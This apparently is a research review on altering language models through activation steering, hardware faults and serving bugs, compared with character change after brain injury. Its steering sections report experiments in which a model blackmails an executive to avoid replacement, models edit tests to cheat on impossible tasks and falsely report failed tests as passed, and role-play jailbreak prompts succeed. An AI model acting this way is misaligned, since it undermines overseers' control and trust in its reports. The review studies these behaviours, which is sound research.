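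Berg and Kaiser also examined when this link between appraisal and choice appears during training. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers publish copies from several stages of training, the link was nearly absent after pretraining and grew mainly during a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The direction barely changed after pretraining, so alignment training apparently taught the model to act on a representation it already had.

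*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a similar direction in Qwen3 8B that tracks whether the current attempt at a problem is likely to succeed. Moving the activations along it changed how confident the model was and how often it went back to try another approach. This direction also seems to be an appraisal, in this case of the model's own progress.

In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical assessment of the emotion study and two similar ones, Williams (2026) argues that the vectors might instead encode preferences, judgments about what is valuable, beliefs about someone else's feelings, or role-play, since an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. The role-play reading is hard to dismiss because Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotion vectors specific to the Assistant. The same ones are active for users and for characters in stories.

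Williams also argues that a state resembling pleasure or displeasure should motivate a model to seek more or less of something, and that the emotion study offers little evidence of this. Berg and Kaiser reported some evidence a month later. They gave OLMo 2 32B a tool for cancelling an unexplained "adjustment" to its internal states. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 7% under random steering and 4% to 5% under positive steering. It acted as if the negative state was worth ending, but it seldom chose to add positive steering to itself.

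### Blackmail and cheating

Steering can also change what a model does under pressure. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes a test in which the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the early version's rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

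The effect on blackmail didn't depend simply on whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Williams points out that the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. A moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased it, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less.

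Anthropic found the same pattern in programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. With the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a reader would have seen no sign of the change there.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report exact rates for a similar experiment on open models and give better evidence about what the steering changed. They made a vector from stories, none involving cheating, about everyday tasks going badly or well, such as tuning a piano or getting a soufflé to rise. They then gave Qwen3.6 27B a programming task whose tests contradicted each other and told it not to modify the tests.

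Without steering, the model cheated in 97% of runs, mostly by editing the tests. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 0.25 lowered this to 39%. Subtracting a "desperation" vector at the same strength lowered it only to 64%, and a random vector had no effect. A vector for nostalgia, chosen as an unrelated emotion, lowered it to 83%, so part of the reduction may not be specific to how the task is going. On a second task, where the model normally cheated 41% of the time, adding the first vector at the same strength raised the rate to 87%.

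Subtracting more of the vector reduced cheating further, but for a different reason.

| Strength | Runs with cheating | Replies noting the contradiction, in runs without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

With steering at −0.25, the model still recognized that it couldn't satisfy the tests, and its scores on ability tests stayed within two points of normal. When it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. The steering seems to have changed how long the model was disposed to keep trying honestly before breaking a rule, rather than removing an ability or giving it a false belief about the task.

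At −0.5, the model never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed. If it believed the work was finished, it had no reason to cheat. This copy would get a perfect score on an evaluation that counted only cheating. A solvable version of the task would also miss the problem, because there the model would be right to believe that the tests had passed. It solved that version in all 20 runs.

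Results varied between models. In GPT-OSS 20B, subtracting the vector cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on a different task, but adding it caused no increase. In Gemma 4 31B, steering could raise or lower cheating on the impossible tests, but it had no effect on a task whose instructions didn't make clear whether the shortcut was allowed. The steering strengths that worked in Qwen were about ten times the natural rise along the vector before the model cheats, so the vector probably accounts for only part of ordinary cheating.

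### Steered choices in economic games

Sun and Zhang's experiments with money are stronger evidence of a changed value, because they applied the vector the whole time the model was writing its answer, instead of attaching it to one option. They instructed Qwen2.5 7B to respond altruistically or selfishly to 50 moral dilemmas, and made an altruism vector from the difference between the two conditions. They didn't scale this vector to a standard length before multiplying it by the strength, so their strengths aren't comparable with those above.

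In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3. The second player can't respond, so a changed belief about what that player would do can't explain the increase. The model also offered more in the Ultimatum Game, in which the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing, and in a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss. It cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shift toward generosity appeared in several games, as you would expect if the model's values had changed.

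There are still reasons to doubt that steering changed the model's preferences. Steering away from altruism made the model only slightly more selfish at moderate strengths, and at strengths beyond −2 the model gave more in two of the games. The vector also came from answers that the model wrote under instruction, so adding it may have much the same effect as telling the model to act generously. An altruism vector made this way could include some of the general instruction-following component that Han and colleagues found.

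Steering also sometimes affected what the model wrote differently from what it did. In the compensation game, the strongest steering tripled an AI judge's rating of the model's altruism but increased the model's payment by only half. In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the model talk more about rebuilding confidence, which the judge rated as forgiving, but the model sent less money.

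Sun and Zhang made separate vectors for what the model expects of others. These changed its predictions about the other player more than the altruism and forgiveness vectors did. If researchers can change a model's expectations and its generosity somewhat independently, they can compare the effects of each change with the behavior of an altered copy. The closer match could help show whether the copy's beliefs or its desires changed.

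### Side effects on other behaviors

A vector made from examples of one trait seldom changes only that trait. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) examined 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They found vectors that reliably changed 47 to 52 of these behaviors, depending on the model. They applied each vector at five strengths, all low enough to keep the text coherent, and an AI judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviors.

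In 33% to 50% of the pairs, steering one behavior significantly changed the other. That is 22 to 33 side effects per vector, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In the smallest model, steering toward taking the initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

One pattern, in which answers became either terse or more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, explained about 64% of the variance in all these effects. Many side effects are therefore changes in style and give little evidence of a change in values. But about half of the significant couplings remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data, so it isn't the whole explanation.

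The effects were often asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviors where steering toward either one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

This undermines a common safety check, which measures the angle between two vectors on the assumption that vectors pointing in similar directions have similar effects. The angle is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict effects whose sign depends on the order. Angle-based measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to the refusal vector also didn't predict how much a vector would change refusals, so someone who adds a vector for an unrelated trait still has to test refusals directly.

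Random vectors changed the judged scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from particular directions, not just any disturbance. Raj's random vectors also had almost no effect on average. However, *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

These results need not conflict, because a rare but serious change can barely move an average. Only one of Ong and colleagues' six sets of prompts dealt with borderline harmful requests. Suppose a random vector made 13% of the answers in that set jump from the bottom of the judge's scale to the top, a rise of three points. The average over all six sets would rise by 0.13 × 3/6, or 0.065 points, which is less than the smallest effect the study could detect, about 0.10.

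Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average, as they did for Kaya's random weight changes. But a compliance rate that starts at 0% can't go down, so any change must be an increase.

### How firmly does training fix a model's character?

Some vectors change many traits together by changing which character the model plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average when the model answered as its usual self. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and it points toward the character that alignment training is meant to produce.

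Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on another identity completely. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen3 32B to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When steered, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Steering models toward the Assistant made role-play prompts designed to get harmful answers work significantly less often. Without steering, these prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time. In most cases the steered models still discussed the question but gave a harmless answer.

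Ordinary conversation can also move a model along this axis. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with programming or editing, and drifted away when users revealed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The most recent message predicted the model's position well. The further a model was from the Assistant, the more often it answered a harmful request on the next turn, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

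Lu and colleagues conclude that alignment training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) seem to find the opposite in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. When they steered two models toward 53 traits, the traits a model already showed by default, such as being goal-oriented or ethical in its work, barely changed. The traits that increased most were ones outside those defaults, including exaggeration, sycophancy and making things up.

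Much of this contrast arises because Zeng and colleagues only added trait vectors and never subtracted them. They also classed a trait as a default only if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, so small gains were part of the definition. Their results show that it is hard to give a model more of a trait it already has, but taking that trait away could still be easy. Their experiments with two vectors at once are better evidence that defaults are robust. Two non-default traits sometimes weakened each other badly, but this never happened when one of the pair was a default.

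To hold a model closer to its usual character, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which steers only when the activations move too far from the Assistant. The formula is:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the Assistant direction scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activation extends in that direction, and *τ* is the lowest value allowed. If *τ* is 5 and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is 3, the bracket equals −2, so the program adds 2*v*, which raises ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ to 5. If ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes.

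Lu and colleagues applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to the role-play prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the value of *τ* based on results from those same prompts and tests, so the cap may work less well on new ones.

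## What do hardware faults and serving errors do to a model's behavior?

A random hardware fault usually has no visible effect, crashes the program, or makes the model's output wrong or garbled. Errors in the software that serves a model to its users can also cause odd or poor answers. The main fault studies measured accuracy, crashes and types of nonsense output, but not refusals, bias or preferences, so whether a fault can shift a model's values is untested. The arithmetic of bit flips suggests that such a shift would be rare.

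### How bits flip

A memory chip holds each bit as a small electric charge or voltage. High-energy particles, voltage noise, heat and aging can disturb it and flip the bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Flips become more likely as transistors shrink and as engineers lower the voltage to save energy.

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each block of data. If one bit in the block flips, the check bits reveal which one, and the memory restores it. The usual designs can detect two flips in a block but not repair them. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) points out that some graphics chips and some of the memory inside them lack full protection. Error-correcting memory also can't catch a mistake in a calculation, because the result is already wrong when it reaches the memory.

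*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists typical error rates, meaning the share of bits that are wrong. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so these rates give the following numbers of flips.

| Hardware | Share of bits that are wrong | Flips in 128 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory in a data center | 10^−12 to 10^−11 | 0.13 to 1.3 |
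| On-chip memory at normal voltage | 10^−10 to 10^−8 | 13 to 1,280 |
| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 1,280 to 12,800 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 128,000 to 1.28 million |

On-chip memory holds only a small part of such a model at any moment, so fewer weights would be wrong at once than the two middle rows show.

### What one flip does to a number

The damage depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and seven for the fraction (the digits). The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so its exponent is −1. The format adds 127 to every exponent before storing it, so it stores −1 as 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight bits adds 128 to the stored exponent, and the number becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the fraction only changes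 0.5 to about 0.504.

Float16, another 16-bit format, has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, so its worst case is much milder.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result in bfloat16 | Result in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | 32,768 |

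An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so one flip can move it by at most 128 steps on its scale, which is about the size of the largest weight in its group. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from flips in quantized integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float32 has as many exponent bits as bfloat16 but twice as many bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the dangerous exponent bit. Quantizing a model to integers adds rounding errors but makes it less vulnerable to bit flips.

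The top exponent bit also stood out in their accuracy tests, which mostly used float16. The small model Phi-3.5-mini normally answered 84.0% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Flipping that bit in one of its activations reduced the score to 62.8%, while flips in other positions left it above 80%.

### Why some faults crash the program

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the working storage of a graphics chip while it ran six small models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. They ran each model 4,000 times, with one to eight random faults per run. They counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or if even one output token changed.

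On average, 21.7% of runs were abnormal with one fault and 85.6% with eight. If each fault has a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, eight independent faults should do so in 1 − 0.783^8, or about 86%, of runs. So the faults don't seem to have made one another much worse.

Whether a fault crashes the program depends largely on what the corrupted number was used for. Chips use whole numbers to calculate where data is in memory. If a bit flip moves an address outside the program's memory, the chip reports an error and the program stops. A corrupted weight or activation is usually still a valid number, so the calculation continues. Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent errors and found that 89% came from wrong numerical values and 11% from wrong addresses. In one case, a single flip changed a value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37, and the program kept running.

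Crashes increased much faster than silent errors as the number of faults rose. Chai and colleagues suggest this is because a run has to finish before it can give a wrong answer, and a run with eight faults is likely to crash first. Crashes were common whichever bit flipped, but silent errors were concentrated in the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit caused silent errors in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits.

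Silent errors are more worrying than crashes for a model's values, because a crash is obvious and produces no answer. But many of the silent errors Chai and colleagues found may have been harmless changes of wording, since they counted any changed token.

### How models absorb errors

Huang and colleagues studied silent errors in three models of 4 to 9 billion weights, using 13 tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. They flipped one random bit per run and ran each question ten times. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 5 points on tests that required a written answer.

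Models can tolerate many errors because each layer adds its result to a running total and rescales it, which dilutes a single bad value. Faults in the last three or four layers did more damage because few layers remained to correct them. On the yes-or-no questions, a calculation error lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5% if it occurred while the model was generating its first word. Later errors had no effect because the model had already answered.

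An error in a calculation directly affects only one pass through the model, while a flipped weight stays wrong until someone reloads it. When the fault occurred as the model read a programming task, calculation errors lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2%, and weight errors lowered it to 38.2%.

Giving Phi more worked examples in the prompt also helped. On a science test, its accuracy under faults rose from 78.5% with no examples to 81.8% with ten, while its accuracy without faults stayed fairly stable. The examples may have widened its decision margins, though the experiment didn't measure those margins.

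TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, was the closest this study came to testing dispositions. Average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.4% in the worst condition, a smaller drop than on the yes-or-no questions. Even a large drop would have been weak evidence of a less truthful disposition, because random damage lowers accuracy on almost any test.

### From bad reasoning to gibberish

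Wen and colleagues corrupted the weights of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters at error rates from 10^−12 to 10^−4. They sorted the bad answers into four types: fluent but illogical answers, answers that switched between languages, answers that stopped early, and strings of meaningless tokens.

At low error rates, most bad answers were fluent but illogical. On competition mathematics, some answers switched languages or stopped early as the rate rose, and at still higher rates most bad answers were gibberish. On programming tasks, most bad answers were illogical up to a rate of 10^−9, and above that every corrupted answer was gibberish. At 10^−9, a 16-bit model with 7 billion weights would have about 112 flipped bits, about seven of them top exponent bits. Flipping a top exponent bit can make a weight enormous, and a handful of such weights is probably enough to turn the text into gibberish.

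The results at the lowest rates are less informative. At a rate of 10^−12, the same model would have 0.11 bit flips on average, so about nine in ten supposedly corrupted copies would contain none. Small models often reason badly about hard mathematics, so some of the illogical answers may have been ordinary mistakes.

Wen and colleagues call all four types hallucinations, which is a reasonable name for fluent nonsense, but an illogical proof is different from a changed preference. If a corrupted copy of a model gave dangerous medical advice, its poor reasoning would be enough to explain the advice.

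### Defective chips

These experiments scattered flips at random, but a defective chip can make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they gave wrong results without reporting an error. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values from the attention calculations were wrong, while three others made no errors in the same test. Errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free periods.

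Ma and colleagues cite reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated silent data corruption occurred once every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

The study examined training, where an error can permanently change the model's weights. Most of the models trained further on faulty machines did about as well as one trained on a healthy machine, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. One exception scored zero on a reading test after its training went wrong near the end. A fault during training can therefore produce a different model that works about as well, but the tests covered only skills, so they can't show whether its dispositions also differed.

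### When the serving software is at fault

A model can also misbehave when its weights and chips are fine. In August and September 2025, three software bugs affected Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. According to a condensed version of McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the bug affected only about 0.8% of requests until the company made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages usually went there too.

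The second bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and syntax errors appeared in code.

The third error was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so different steps could give different tokens the highest probability. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens also sometimes returned completely wrong results. The most likely token could then disappear from the list of candidates.

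A wide decision margin helps protect against rounding errors, but not against this last bug. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to a word that begins a refusal. A small disturbance would rarely change that choice, but a program that deletes the top candidate always would. The model might still refuse, because the next candidate could also begin a refusal, and Ri and colleagues found that the tendency to refuse is largely in place before the first word. Nobody has reported that the bug made Claude comply with harmful requests.

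Anthropic's tests, including its safety evaluations, missed the problems that users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug was also intermittent, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives August 5 as the start of the first bug, about a month before the fix.

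Complaints about a model's behavior can also have causes outside the systems that run it. When users said in early 2026 that Claude had become worse, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The systems that run the model were unaffected.

### Small differences between identical requests

A server can give different answers to the same request even when its hardware and software work as designed, because its workload affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

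Thinking Machines found that the same group of requests always gives the same result, so the calculation isn't random. But keeping the order of additions constant slows the server down. A test of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed-order versions.

Server load is unrelated to what a user asks, so there's little reason to expect these differences to favor one political side or one kind of request. They can still change a model's answer when two options are almost equally likely, and a researcher comparing an altered copy with its reference model could mistake them for an effect of the alteration.

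### Could a random fault shift a model's values?

Steering can change preferences because researchers choose its direction. A random disturbance would almost always point in a different direction. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. A random push would therefore have to be 32 times as long as a typical activation to move the activations as far along a particular trait's direction as steering at a strength of 0.5 does. A much smaller random push would almost certainly make the model's text incoherent.

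A bit flip, however, could push a model's activations in a direction learned in training rather than a random one, if the changed weight left one neuron far more active than usual. Su and colleagues changed how strongly a model expressed a value by editing as few as 10 neurons, which gives this idea some support. For a fault to do the same, it would have to hit a neuron tied to the trait and stay in memory from one request to the next. The change would also have to be large enough to alter decisions but small enough to leave the text fluent. Few flips fall in that range, because most barely change the weight and a flip in the top exponent bit usually makes it enormous.

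A fault or serving error is more likely to remove a disposition than to add one. Random steering in *The Rogue Scalpel* and some of Kaya's random changes to the weights made models comply with more harmful requests. But Kaya's changes affected all the rounded weights at once, and a few flipped bits may do far less. As with pruning, a drop in refusals would suggest weaker control more than new values.

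Corrupted models sometimes switch languages, which is the best sign that a fault can cause an organized change. Huang and colleagues saw a DeepSeek model drift from English into Chinese, the other main language of its training text. The model could already write Chinese, so the fault only had to trigger that ability. Models can also play many characters besides the Assistant, so a fault might conceivably make one switch characters. That would be the most plausible route to a coherent shift, but none of these fault studies reports a case.

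Deliberate bit flips are a separate danger, because an attacker who can choose the bits doesn't depend on luck.

An experiment on accidental faults would not be hard to run. The software that Huang and colleagues built can inject faults into many kinds of model during any task, including a refusal test or a series of choices between outcomes. Researchers would need to test many copies with different faults and exclude the copies that became incoherent.

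## What does brain injury show about changes of character?

Researchers can't deliberately damage human brains, so the evidence on injury and character comes from accidents, tumors, disease and electrical implants. Brain damage can change how people behave without impairing their intelligence or their knowledge of moral rules. In most well-studied cases, the patients seem to have lost restraint or an emotional response, and only a few cases suggest that the patient developed a new desire.

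### Phineas Gage

The most famous case, that of Phineas Gage, is also one of the weakest. On September 13, 1848, Gage, a 25-year-old railroad worker, was preparing a blast in Vermont when the charge went off early and drove an iron rod through his skull. The rod destroyed part of his frontal lobe, but he stayed conscious and lived for more than 11 years.

*The neurobiology of moral sense* (Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues, 2013) tells the usual story of an efficient and serious foreman who became insolent, unreliable and so foul-mouthed that people warned women not to stay near him for long. His friends no longer recognized him, and his employers refused to take him back.

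This story comes mainly from John Harlow, the local doctor who treated Gage. He published his detailed account of the change about 20 years after the accident and eight years after Gage's death. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, calls the account very general and in many respects vague. Its dates are also unreliable. *A Wonderful Skull*, a summary of Harlow's paper written at the time, puts Gage's death in May 1861, a year later than the date historians now give.

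Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon, disagreed with Harlow. He had Gage under his care in Boston for several weeks about a year after the accident, and in *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar* he declared Gage fully recovered in body and mind. Both men had theories to defend. Harlow leaned toward phrenology, which gave each trait its own place in the brain, while Bigelow opposed the idea that mental functions have fixed locations.

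Gage's later life is evidence against the claim that his injury ruined his character. He worked with horses on a farm, then moved to Chile and drove a stagecoach, where he had to keep to a timetable, deal with passengers and look after the animals. A doctor who met him in South America saw "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". Neither that doctor nor Bigelow had known Gage before the accident, so they couldn't say whether he had changed, but they would probably have noticed constant lying or violence. *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage* also concludes that he adjusted moderately well.

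Gage's behavior soon after the accident could also have had causes other than the rod. He went through infection, fever and coma, and the accident permanently damaged his left eye. Schleim suggests that the railroad's refusal to rehire him may have provoked some of the insults that Harlow reported. Of 25 journal articles that Schleim assessed, 23 described a change of personality and 13 described something like psychopathy, but only four mentioned Gage's later work and stable life, and one considered another explanation. Gage probably did behave differently for a time, but the record doesn't support much more than that.

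### Knowing the rules without following them

Patients whom psychologists have tested provide better evidence. Many of them have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had lost much of this region when surgeons removed a tumor. His intelligence remained well above average, but he couldn't hold a job, went bankrupt in a risky business and divorced twice.

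Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested EVR's social knowledge by asking him to think of ways to handle awkward situations, predict the consequences of actions and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better. He could evidently say what a person ought to do, but this knowledge did not guide his own life. Marazziti and colleagues describe the same combination in other patients, who scored normally on traditional tests but had marked changes in personality.

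Damasio proposes that these patients lack the feelings that normally make a bad option unattractive before a person has reasoned about it. An interview wouldn't reveal this loss, because patients can describe the right choice without having to resist a wrong one.

The patients' judgments can change too. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with vmPFC damage. In one, soldiers are hunting for hidden villagers, and a parent can save the others only by smothering a crying baby. The patients approved of such acts more often than healthy people or people with other brain injuries did. They answered normally when the dilemma involved no direct personal harm, or when the harm was direct but nearly everyone gives the same answer.

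Lost self-control can't explain this, because nobody was tempting the patients to do anything. But they may not have acquired a new value. Most people think that saving more lives is better and also recoil from killing a baby. If an injury weakens that recoil, answers should change mainly where the two reactions are closely balanced. Similarly, a disturbance to a language model mainly changes choices with narrow decision margins. The patients hadn't become purely calculating, either. In a separate study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that people with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game more often than others did, although this cost them money.

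Age at the time of injury seems to matter. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. They behaved much like patients injured as adults, but they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. Adults who suffer the same damage may still know the rules because they learned them before the injury. That would explain why EVR did so well on the tests, but two patients are too few to settle the question.

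### Frontotemporal dementia

Disease can cause similar changes in many more people. Frontotemporal dementia is a group of illnesses in which the frontal and temporal lobes gradually waste away. In the behavioral variant, conduct usually changes before memory does. Patients may become rude, impulsive or indifferent to their families, often without noticing the change. Some relatives feel they are living with a different person.

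A German review of offending in dementia, *Delinquentes Verhalten im Rahmen frontotemporaler Demenzen und der Alzheimer-Erkrankung* (Haußmann, Krug and colleagues, 2021), reports that about half of people with frontotemporal dementia commit an offense during the illness, compared with about a tenth of those with Alzheimer's disease. These figures include acts that never reach the police or a court. When a case does reach court, experts have to judge how far the disease excuses the patient.

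General mental decline is a poor explanation for the offenses, given the contrast with Alzheimer's, which also damages memory and reasoning. Haußmann and colleagues attribute the offenses to patients misreading social signals, feeling less empathy and controlling their impulses less well. Offenses by people with Alzheimer's are less often violent and tend to result from cognitive failures.

In a 2005 study of 28 patients with frontotemporal dementia, Mario Mendez and colleagues found that 16 had done things such as stealing, making unwanted sexual advances or driving dangerously, compared with two people in a group with Alzheimer's. The patients with frontotemporal dementia knew that these acts were wrong but said they couldn't stop themselves. They also claimed to feel remorse, yet showed little concern about the consequences. Poor impulse control explains their failure to stop better than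 it explains their lack of concern, which suggests that they had also come to care less about other people.

### A tumor that grew back

In 2003 Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the case that comes closest to an experiment. A 40-year-old teacher began collecting child sexual abuse images and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and offered a treatment program instead of prison, but the program expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients. The night before his sentencing, he went to a hospital with a severe headache. A scan showed a large tumor pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, the region above the eye sockets that overlaps the vmPFC.

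After surgeons removed the tumor, the urges stopped. He completed a treatment program, and about seven months later he returned to his family. Then the headaches came back, and he secretly began collecting pornography again. A new scan showed that the tumor had regrown. Surgeons removed it again, and the behavior stopped.

The behavior appeared and disappeared twice along with the tumor. This is strong evidence that the tumor contributed to it, since a single change after a single illness could easily be a coincidence. Fear of prison is a weaker explanation for why the behavior stopped, because the same threat hadn't restrained him before the first operation.

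The case doesn't show which part of the brain was responsible. The tumor was large, and while it was there the man also had trouble writing and copying simple drawings, so it must have disturbed other regions. The case also can't show how often such a tumor leads to offending. One expert told the Science Media Centre, a British organization that collects scientists' comments for journalists, that doctors write up patients who commit crimes after a brain injury but seldom those whose conduct stays the same.

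It is also unclear whether the tumor created a desire or released one. The man said he had known his conduct was wrong, but that the urge had overridden his restraint. He had been interested in pornography since his youth but denied any earlier attraction to children. If that was true, lost restraint can't be the whole explanation, because there would have been nothing to restrain. But he had obvious reasons to deny it, and nobody had examined him before the tumor grew. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* lists him among patients whose attraction to children appeared after brain damage, and the location of the damage varied widely from patient to patient.

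### Can scattered injuries share a network?

When injuries in different places seem to have the same effect, neurologists often suspect that the places belong to one network. Lesion network mapping, which dates from 2015, is a way to look for that network. *Functional and structural lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders* (Nabizadeh and Aarabi, 2023) describes four steps. Researchers trace each patient's lesion (the damaged area) onto a standard brain atlas. They use scans of healthy people, often 1,000 of them, to find other regions whose activity normally rises and falls with that area's. They keep the strongest connections, then overlay the patients' maps to see which regions most of the lesions connect to. The patients don't need scans of their own brain networks.

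Richard Darby, Michael Fox and colleagues used this method in 2018 on 17 people whose criminal behavior began after a brain lesion. Their offenses ranged from theft to murder. All 17 lesion sites were connected to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 were connected to the vmPFC, according to Vanderbilt Health's *Network mapping provides insights into moral decision making*. A second group of 23 offenders, for whom it was less certain that the lesion came before the crime, gave a nearly identical map. The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017) reports that healthy people use this network for moral decisions, but not for cognitive control or empathy. It adds that not everyone with such lesions will commit crimes.

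Dugré and Potvin (2022) reanalyzed the same 17 cases in *The origins of evil*. Case reports described the antisocial behavior an average of nine years after the lesion, so other causes could have contributed. Dugré and Potvin also point out that the brain may reorganize after an injury, which scans of healthy people can't show. When they used 143 brain-imaging studies of antisocial people instead, no region appeared in more than five of the 17 maps.

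In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 61 published cases of people who became aggressive or irritable after a brain lesion. The lesions formed two groups. In 14 patients, they connected mainly to the anterior cingulate cortex, and the map resembled one for akinetic mutism, a condition in which people almost stop moving and speaking although they aren't paralyzed. Miller and colleagues therefore link this group to disturbed motivation. In the other 47, the lesions connected mainly to the vmPFC, and the map resembled one for disinhibition in frontotemporal dementia.

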